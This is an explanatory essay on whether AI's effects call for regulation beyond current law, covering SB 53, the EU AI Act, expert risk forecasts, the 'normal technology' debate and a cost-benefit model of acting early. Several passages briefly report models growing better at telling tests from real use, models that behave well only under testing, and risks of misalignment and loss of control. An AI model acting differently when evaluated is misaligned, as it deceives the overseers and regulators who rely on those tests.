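# Does the scale of AI's effects require regulation beyond current frameworks?

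## What is being claimed, and which frameworks are said to fall short?

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards and public powers that constrain how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Much of it already exists, and the dispute is over whether more is needed. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 US attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the government regulates to protect public health (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The federal Attorney General, Todd Blanche, opposed new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had told reporters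 that there were already a lot of criminal laws and that regulating AI was not the Justice Department's role (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026).

People who disagree about whether current law is adequate are often thinking of different laws, so part of their dispute is over what "current law" means.

### Models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that its developer did not build it for one task. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) contrasts general-purpose models with older predictive models, which might only score job applicants or borrowers. A single general-purpose model can write a children's story, draft a contract and check a computer program, and different rules govern each of those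 tasks.

Legislators who want to regulate AI models themselves, and not just their uses, need a property they can measure, usually computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Wang and Barocas think such technical measures are often poor proxies for harm because they don't measure how people use the model. The threshold will also become outdated, and California's legislature has ordered a state department to reassess the definition by the start of 2027 and every year after that.

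The developer is the company that builds a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. A clinic that runs its appointment line on OpenAI's model is a deployer, while OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public. (In SB 53, "deploy" refers to the developer making a model available to others.) The developer usually knows most about the model and the deployer knows most about the patient or job applicant affected, so a legal duty placed on the wrong one may achieve little.

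### Kinds of law

General law applies whatever technology a person uses. It includes tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, and the laws on contract, fraud, consumer protection and discrimination. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) describes the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the agency presumes discrimination if one group passes a selection at less than 80 per cent of another group's rate. If an employer's software passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, so the agency would presume discrimination, just as it would if a manager had made the same selections.

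AI-specific law creates duties because a product or activity involves AI. New York City, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the software for bias. An employer who sorts applications by hand has no such duty.

Soft law covers standards, codes and pledges that no court enforces directly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the largest US AI companies signed a set of safety standards. The standards are not legally binding, as the title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* indicates. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* adds that the document leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations. California has already turned one voluntary practice into law. Its legislature found that the major developers were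 publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently enough, and it required the large ones to publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into commitments that the public can monitor and enforce.

Laws also differ in when they apply. Ex ante regulation imposes duties before harm occurs. For example, before a company may sell a new drug, a regulator examines the trial evidence and can refuse approval. Ex post liability applies after harm occurs. If an approved drug turns out to be defective, an injured patient can sue, and a court can make the manufacturer pay. Approval can prevent an injury altogether, but only if the regulator thought to look for the danger, and it delays good drugs along with bad ones. A lawsuit responds to an actual injury, but it needs a victim who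 can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay.

Most countries use both regulation and liability for medicines, and each can correct the other. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout points out that failure-to-warn lawsuits forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout also argues that the threat of liability changes behaviour in advance, because investors avoid products that might bring ruinous claims.

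Both general law and AI-specific law can apply either before or after harm occurs. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices under general law, whatever technology they contain. Arnold and Musser note that in 2023 the FDA used this old authority to set testing and labelling conditions, before any harm, for software that detects lesions during endoscopy. An AI-specific statute, on the other hand, could do no more than make it easier to sue after harm has occurred.

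### The argument in four premises

With those terms in place, the case for going beyond current frameworks looks like this:

1. The effects of AI, good and bad, will be very large.
2. Current frameworks cannot handle effects of that size.
3. Further rules would do more good than harm.
4. No single kind of actor (government, company, university or nonprofit) can supply those rules alone.

The full conclusion that these actors must build something further together depends on all four claims. Someone who doubts that the effects will be large can treat AI as one more product. Someone who expects enormous effects but trusts existing law will ask for enforcement. Someone who admits there is a gap in the law may still leave it open if every proposed rule looks worse. And someone who accepts everything except the claim that the actors must do this together will want governments to act without the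 companies' help.

The scale of AI's effects does not by itself show that new regulation is needed, though public argument often assumes it does. Large dangers make having no rules more harmful, but a bad rule also does more harm when the benefits at stake are large. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention benefits in medicine and wildfire forecasting as well as the risks of biological attacks and loss of control.

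"Cannot handle" is the vaguest phrase in the argument. In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, the governance researcher Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez made it more specific by classifying 50 present or future gaps in US law that he found in the academic literature. In 42 per cent of them, it was unclear which legal category fitted the technology. In another 26 per cent, a rule covered cases it should not or missed cases it should have covered. In Colorado, for instance, a drunk person riding home in a fully self-driving car might be held responsible for a fatal crash. In 20 per cent, AI had made or would make the rule obsolete. Only 12 per cent, or six gaps, were new problems that required their own government action, and Gutierrez thought that adapting existing policies could work even for these.

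The categories are more useful than the percentages. A count gives an outdated discount on car insurance the same weight as confusion over autonomous weapons, so it cannot show whether the few new problems are also the largest. Gutierrez's examples are self-driving cars, diagnostic software and weapons, not general-purpose chatbots, and he allowed that the findings might differ for future applications.

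In *We, the Robots?*, a 2021 legal study, Chesterman defines regulation as public control of a set of activities through rules, standards or supervised self-regulation. He gives states the primary responsibility for it because standards have the most legitimacy when publicly accountable institutions endorse them. But technology companies already play an outsized role in setting those standards, and Chesterman thinks the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems make the problem impossible for any one state to confront alone. The premise about joint supply of rules therefore requires only that each actor has something the others lack, not that all contribute equally.

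### Four degrees of going further

Further regulation can mean enforcing existing law more strictly, clarifying or amending it, adding AI-specific duties, or creating new public powers and institutions. A lawsuit illustrates how much these options differ. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. He argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals. Another suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical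 advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that advice on a man's mental health broke California law.

Stricter enforcement mostly needs staff, money and the will to sue, and can be done without a new statute. Winters is trying to use existing law, and public officials can do the same. *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are policing AI with consumer-protection, privacy and professional-licensing laws. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, as saying there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

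If a court decides that a licensing statute for human doctors does not cover software, the legislature could amend the statute to cover it. It could also leave the substance alone and change the procedure, which Arnold and Musser think can matter just as much. In the 1970s Congress let private citizens sue polluters, and in 1991 it let people who received robocalls and junk faxes sue to enforce the rules. A similar reform for chatbots might let injured patients sue as a group, or make the company prove that its testing was adequate. A person could support Winters's lawsuit and still oppose the broader licensing law, because a definition of medical practice wide enough to cover ChatGPT might also cover a useful health website.

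An AI-specific duty would bind OpenAI because its product is an AI model. The company might, for example, have to test the model's medical answers before release and report serious errors afterwards. Someone who supported the amended licensing law could object to this duty. Wang and Barocas argue that the behaviour of a general-purpose model depends so much on how people adapt and use it that testing the model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. A compulsory test might therefore be expensive while providing little assurance of safety.

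New public powers would let officials do what they cannot do today, such as order a model off the market until its medical answers improve. Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, and Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combined it with a duty of care for AI companies. An international agency with authority over several countries' developers would go further. Many people who favour mandatory testing would support neither, because they fear regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to shape the body meant to restrain it.

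People can support different levels of regulation for different harms. Bad medical advice injures patients one at a time and leaves someone who can sue. The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, by contrast, involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A person could reasonably want only better enforcement for medical chatbots, but also want a power to block the release of models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

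Support for one degree does not rule out support for another, since prosecutors can use existing statutes while Congress writes new ones. Three weeks after her remark about existing law, Khan said that "Congress needs to legislate", and ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as precedents. The Senate draft is harder to classify because it would add federal duties and powers while overriding state AI laws (known as preemption). Whether that amounts to more regulation depends on what the states would lose.

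### Further than what?

Arnold and Musser wrote that observers in business, the media, universities and government seemed convinced in August 2023 that AI was "more or less unregulated". This was false, because general law already applied to AI, but it was close to the truth about AI-specific duties on American frontier developers. Regulators had also made little use of general law. The FTC, for example, had not yet accused any specific AI company of breaking the law.

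"Current frameworks" refers to different laws now than it did in 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The claim that no law requires a frontier developer to report a serious safety incident was true of California in 2023. As of December 2026 it is false there, though it may still be true in neighboring states. A claim that there is a gap in the law can therefore be checked only if it specifies the law, the place and the date.

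The baseline of current law can also shrink. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, observed in October 2026 that Brussels was delaying parts of its AI Act, and federal preemption could remove state duties that companies already follow. Bills do not count as current law until they pass, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens in the two chambers of Congress. The models change too, so a statute that was adequate for the systems of 2023 can fall short in 2026 even if its text stays the same.

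### The main camps

Sceptics of new regulation, such as Chisholm and Blanche, want governments to rely first on existing statutes. Enforcement advocates agree that those statutes cover AI but say officials use them too little. A group that regards AI as a "normal technology" would strengthen existing agencies and adapt their rules to each use. Teachout would go further, with much stronger general law and new safety statutes, but rejects a separate legal regime for AI. Advocates of new institutions believe that frontier models are a new class of technology and need their own laws and regulators. Supporters of preemption want federal rules to replace state AI laws, whatever the federal rules contain. Trump and others who favour self-regulation would let companies police themselves under voluntary commitments. Internationalists such as Chesterman want countries to regulate AI together.

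## How large could the effects be, and does uncertainty justify acting early?

The first premise is a forecast that AI's effects will be very large, and forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude about their size. Even if the premise is true, existing law may still be adequate. Electricity transformed almost every industry, but this took decades, so lawmakers could see what went wrong before they wrote rules. A technology is harder to handle under existing law when its harms are too large for anyone to pay for, happen too quickly, cannot be reversed, span many regulators' jurisdictions, or surprise even its makers.

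### Five features that strain the law

The law can't compensate people for a harm so large that nobody can pay for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) first planned to treat any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. After a pilot test, they raised the threshold to $100 billion because estimates already put the damage from some AI risks above $10 billion a year. Those estimates are evidence of heavy annual losses but not of a single disaster, and the case for the largest harms still rests on forecasts.

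Rapid progress in AI is a problem for regulators because a statute can take years to pass. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as the hours a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of the record at the end of the year: 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from AI experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours.

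Some decisions about AI are also irreversible. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose restricting these releases. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. Copies that nobody can withdraw may therefore already be circulating by the time officials establish that a new capability is dangerous.

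The breadth of AI's effects matters because most regulators oversee only one sector. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two AI incidents from 2026, one in May involving RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A health regulator has no authority over a code library and may never hear that a similar incident has just happened there.

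Developers' limited understanding of their own models makes all of this harder, because they cannot design tests for dangers they have not thought of. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that how models work internally remained poorly understood and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A developer could therefore test a model, find nothing wrong and release it with a dangerous capability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

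### What the experts expect

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe useful applications in healthcare, research and education, and report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

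Bengio and colleagues' evidence is strong for some risks and thin for others. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use it in cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, because it is still hard to assess how much the need for materials holds attackers back. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities. They found no effect on overall employment, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

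The report presents four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible. In the first, AI in 2030 still makes things up and needs close supervision. In the last, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. This is a very wide range for a legislator to plan around, though events have already narrowed it a little. The report put the longest software task that AI could reliably complete at about half an hour, doubling every seven months. Reaching three hours would take about 18 months at that pace, but Mythos got there in less than a year. Progress could still stall, but there was no sign of that by May 2026.

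The forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) look more moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

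A median of 2050 doesn't by itself justify waiting, because the definition is demanding and many dangers don't depend on AI meeting it. A model could break into a hospital's computers without being able to outperform accountants and translators. The same panel also expects large effects well before 2050. Experts gave a 70 per cent chance, and superforecasters about 65 per cent, that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' figure included an 11 per cent chance of an effect comparable to the rise of humans. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Most experts (57.5 per cent) and superforecasters (69.8 per cent) also predicted a positive overall impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

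Forecasts like these change often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), every forecaster in its sample who updated between January and April 2026 moved AGI closer, after a year in which only one had done so. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a swing in the opposite direction when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product release changed their view of the whole trajectory. The same question applies to the forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2026.

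### How severe 272 experts think the risks are

Saeri and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked experts directly about harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

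For each of 24 risks, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They did this once for business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

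| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

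Under business as usual the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5. (The panel also rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is, which Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, later compared with the attention that federal documents pay to each.)

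There are good reasons to discount these startling numbers. Many of the panellists work on AI risk, some put themselves forward, and each rated the dangers closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Individual experts also disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated the panel's average answer, not how likely the panel is to be right. Adding up the 18 figures wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several headings.

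The definition of "catastrophic" is also a problem because it covers harms of very different sizes. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for the same category. An expert who expected a very bad year for cybercrime and one who expected a pandemic could both have answered "catastrophic".

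Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but for a far larger catastrophe of about 800 million deaths. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Multiplying probability by deaths gives between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths for the tournaments, and 215,000 for the Delphi estimate of a 21.5 per cent chance of 1 million deaths. The arithmetic is crude, since some of the Delphi experts were surely thinking of financial losses rather than deaths, but it means that a reader can reject the Delphi percentages and still think the stakes are very high.

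The experts also thought that "pragmatic" measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. The survey did not define "pragmatic" or ask which measures would work. It supports the first premise of the argument much better than the third, that further rules would do more good than harm.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they dispute how quickly its effects will arrive. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building products, and both of these from the slow process by which people and firms learn to use the products. Even if a laboratory improves its methods suddenly, a company still has to change its workflows, retrain its staff and find out by trial and error what goes wrong.

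Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

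Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it less useful as an early warning. Even in radiology, where the technology works, AI has not replaced radiologists at the Mayo Clinic. An article in Prospect reports that the clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of AI, said that people should stop training them.

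If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators will usually have time to respond as a new use of AI spreads. This is an argument against drastic rules in advance, but they still think governments must regulate AI as it enters new high-stakes uses. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell adds that the argument does not apply to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is weakest for crime, because a thief can use a new tool immediately, while a hospital needs years to adopt one safely. The journalist Derek Thompson raised a version of this objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), which asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he accepted their view of the labour market but thought that AI's capabilities, some unknown even to its developers, justified "extraordinary" government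 action, including limits on what companies may release.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker need not wait for slow organisational change. They said their view of misuse had always rested on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They are fairly optimistic that defenders do. Software for finding vulnerabilities has outperformed people for years, and anyone can download it, but defenders have made better use of it than attackers because they know their own systems.

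Still, their position became more cautious. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders. In 2026 they acknowledged that AI might upset this balance, that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. So slow diffusion is a decent reason to wait before writing rules about mass unemployment, but a government can learn very little from it about cyberattacks.

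Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by the blogger oliviahelens, objects to the framing. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that the important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Perhaps it will, but it is hard to see what a legislature should do differently as a result.

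Instead of drastic restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, a society's capacity to withstand a shock and recover. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, and against cyberattacks by paying people to find vulnerabilities and extending professional defences to hospitals and small government agencies. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they don't depend on keeping the technology in a few hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would gain a few months at best.

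Resilience is also a form of early action, and it has the same political weakness, because a government has to fund the screening before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in resilience, since it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Both sides of this dispute want governments to act before the harm occurs, but they disagree over whether those actions should bind AI developers.

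### Acting now or waiting a year

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI, so the estimates are personal judgments. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But a government still has to decide whether to act, because waiting is also a choice with uncertain consequences. It can use a calculation to find out which beliefs would change its decision.

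Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call risks of this type "speculative", and count catastrophic misalignment among them, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

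Suppose severe harm from AI is a risk of this type, and a year of further evidence will settle whether the harm is possible. A government can adopt a rule now or wait for the evidence. Let p be the probability that the harm is possible, H its size, C the cost of the rule, e the share of the harm the rule prevents, and s the share of the harm that occurs in the first year.

If the harm turns out to be impossible, a government that acted now has wasted C, and a government that waited has wasted nothing. If the harm is possible, the government pays C in either case, because after waiting it adopts the rule anyway. But waiting leaves the first year's harm, s·H, without any protection, and the rule would have prevented e·s·H of it. Weighting each case by its probability, acting now beats waiting when

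p·e·s·H > (1 − p)·C

In this example, p is 2 per cent, as with the asteroid, and a rule costs $10 billion and prevents half the harm. If the harm is $1,000 billion, the left side is 10·s and the right side is 9.8, so acting now is better only if more than 98 per cent of the harm occurs in the first year. If the harm is $10,000 billion, the left side is 100·s and that threshold drops to 9.8 per cent. The table shows how other changes to the first case affect the result.

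| Case | Acting now wins if s exceeds |
|---|---|
| p = 2%, e = 50%, C = 10, H = 1,000 | 98% |
| H rises to 10,000 | 9.8% |
| H rises to 10,000 and C to 100 | 98% |
| p rises to 20% | 8% |
| e falls to 10% | never (the figure would be 490%) |
| Repeal after a harmless year recovers 8 of the 10 | 19.6% |

If a danger is spread evenly over five years, 20 per cent of the harm falls in the first year. On that assumption, a government should wait in the first case and act in the second. The vague definition of "catastrophic" therefore matters a great deal. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths is the $10,000 billion case, in which acting now is clearly better. The Delphi experts placed a financial loss of $100 billion in the same category, but at p = 2 per cent that loss would not justify a $10 billion rule even if all of it fell in the first year.

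Probability matters just as much. Anyone who accepts the Delphi panel's estimates should use a p of at least 20 per cent for the worst risks, since a harm must be possible in order to happen. At 20 per cent, acting now is the better choice even for a harm of $1,000 billion.

The date when harm becomes unavoidable also matters more than the date when it occurs. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model in March and a criminal uses them three years later, a rule adopted in the meantime cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded. That harm belongs in s, although nothing visible happened in the first year. For the asteroid, s was close to zero, because a collision in 2032 would have left years to prepare after the measurements came in. Whether s is also close to zero for AI depends heavily on open-weight releases and on how quickly businesses and public services come to rely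 on systems they cannot easily switch off.

### What the formula leaves out

A rule may prevent no harm, in which case no amount of danger justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor think some rules would increase the harm. In their view, restricting powerful models to a few companies would leave thousands of products with the same vulnerabilities and deprive defenders of tools. A rule with these effects would do more harm the larger the threat.

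C should include the benefits that a rule delays, which may be very large. If a rule delays a medical model that would have saved lives, those lost lives count towards C, as do the effects of regulatory capture and of rules that outlive their purpose. The first premise therefore works against early action as well as for it. If AI is powerful enough to cause ten times the harm, delaying it may also forgo ten times the benefit, and the third row of the table shows that the two then cancel out. Someone who expects enormous effects needs a further reason to think that a particular rule would prevent the harms and still allow most of the benefits.

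The most doubtful assumption is that a year of evidence will settle the matter. A year without incident does not prove that a catastrophe is impossible, and a model that behaves well only in tests can produce falsely reassuring evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve the differences between the main camps, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that research can settle speculative risks. If governments learn nothing by waiting, then waiting has no value, and the choice depends on whether p·e·H exceeds C. In the first case both equal 10, so a strong argument for waiting becomes a tie. Anyone who wants governments to wait for evidence should be able to say what that evidence is and roughly when it will arrive.

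### Precaution and the Collingridge dilemma

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to this sort of uncertainty. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The formula supports this, since a p of 2 per cent can be enough to justify acting. But whether a measure is cost-effective depends on e and C, and the principle offers no guidance on either.

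Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) want developers of frontier models to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as manufacturers do in aviation and medical devices. They argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. In the formula, this means H is very large compared with C, though they put no figures on either. That is easy to believe for an emergency plan or a reporting duty, but much harder for a long ban on new models. If officials count only the danger from AI and assume a rule has no downside, any danger, however improbable, will justify any rule.

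Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it when the harm is only anticipated, and an even stronger one when a less restrictive alternative exists. Their reason is partly political. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and any estimate of the harm's probability is such a belief. One reply is that the people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to run the risk either.

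In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The computer scientist Michael Littman described the early half of this dilemma when he compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which includes his remark, answers that AI is already in use and that people who wait for clear signs of danger will prepare too late.

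Littman's comparison with cars was fairer when he made it than it is now, because engineers in 2026 have at least an early version of the technology and can test its safeguards. They still can't say much about how systems that nobody has built would fail, so a detailed safety standard written today for the AI of 2030 could easily specify the wrong thing.

The second half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads, changes the calculation. Suppose that a rule adopted after a year's delay would prevent only 25 per cent of the remaining harm instead of 50, because dangerous models have spread in the meantime. With a harm of $10,000 billion, acting now is better than waiting even if none of the harm falls in the first year. With a harm of $1,000 billion, the weaker rule barely changes the result, and s, the share of the harm that falls in the first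 year, still has to exceed 96 per cent to justify acting now. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument for early action only against the very largest harms.

The dilemma is less severe if mistakes are easy to reverse. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. A government would then incur most of C only if the danger is real. The proposal depends on tests that can detect those capabilities, which is a serious weakness if models behave differently when tested.

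Another option is to prepare now and decide later. *Radical Optionality* argues for this because governments need time to build competent institutions. If hiring experts and setting up agencies takes years, a government that starts only when the danger is plain will lack the people to write rules when it needs them. Preparing costs far less than restricting models, and it can also help governments get evidence sooner.

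Bengio and colleagues, who fear the loss of human control over AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider that fear speculative, largely agree on the cheapest measures. Both support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These measures cost little if the danger proves imaginary, but they also prevent little by themselves, since an incident report does no good until someone with the power to act on it reads it. A power to stop a release could prevent far more, but it could also delay a useful model for months. To justify that power on these figures, a government would have to believe either that p is well above 2 per cent or that the harm could run to trillions of dollars.

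## What can existing law already do?

A government that wants to control AI already has laws it can use. Courts award damages for careless design, regulators punish deception, and a US president has emergency powers over industry. If existing law is enough, the second premise of the argument fails, however large AI's effects turn out to be.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had the same dispute about the internet 30 years ago, when Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that it had no real subject. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, pointed out that plenty of lawsuits involve horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But a student who read every case about horse kicks would still understand tort law badly. He argued that students should learn the general rules on injuries, property and sales,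 and then apply them to horses.

Easterbrook also argued that any law he tailored to computer networks would miss its target, because he expected his knowledge of them to be out of date within five years and thought his predictions were worthless. Judges still could not agree on when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, even though photocopiers were hardly changing. He advised lawmakers to do mostly nothing or, failing that, to keep doing what they had been doing.

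Easterbrook did want some new law, though. Nobody had clear property rights in internet domain names, for example, and he thought the government should create them so that people could bargain. If rights are clear and deals are easy to make, the people affected will usually find a better arrangement than a legislator could guess. Since the first allocation of rights would probably be wrong, he wanted it to be easy to reverse.

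This reasoning fits a dispute between a songwriter and a company that wants to train a model on her songs, but it fits a catastrophe much less well. A company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon cannot negotiate with everyone the weapon might kill, and no later bargain would undo the deaths.

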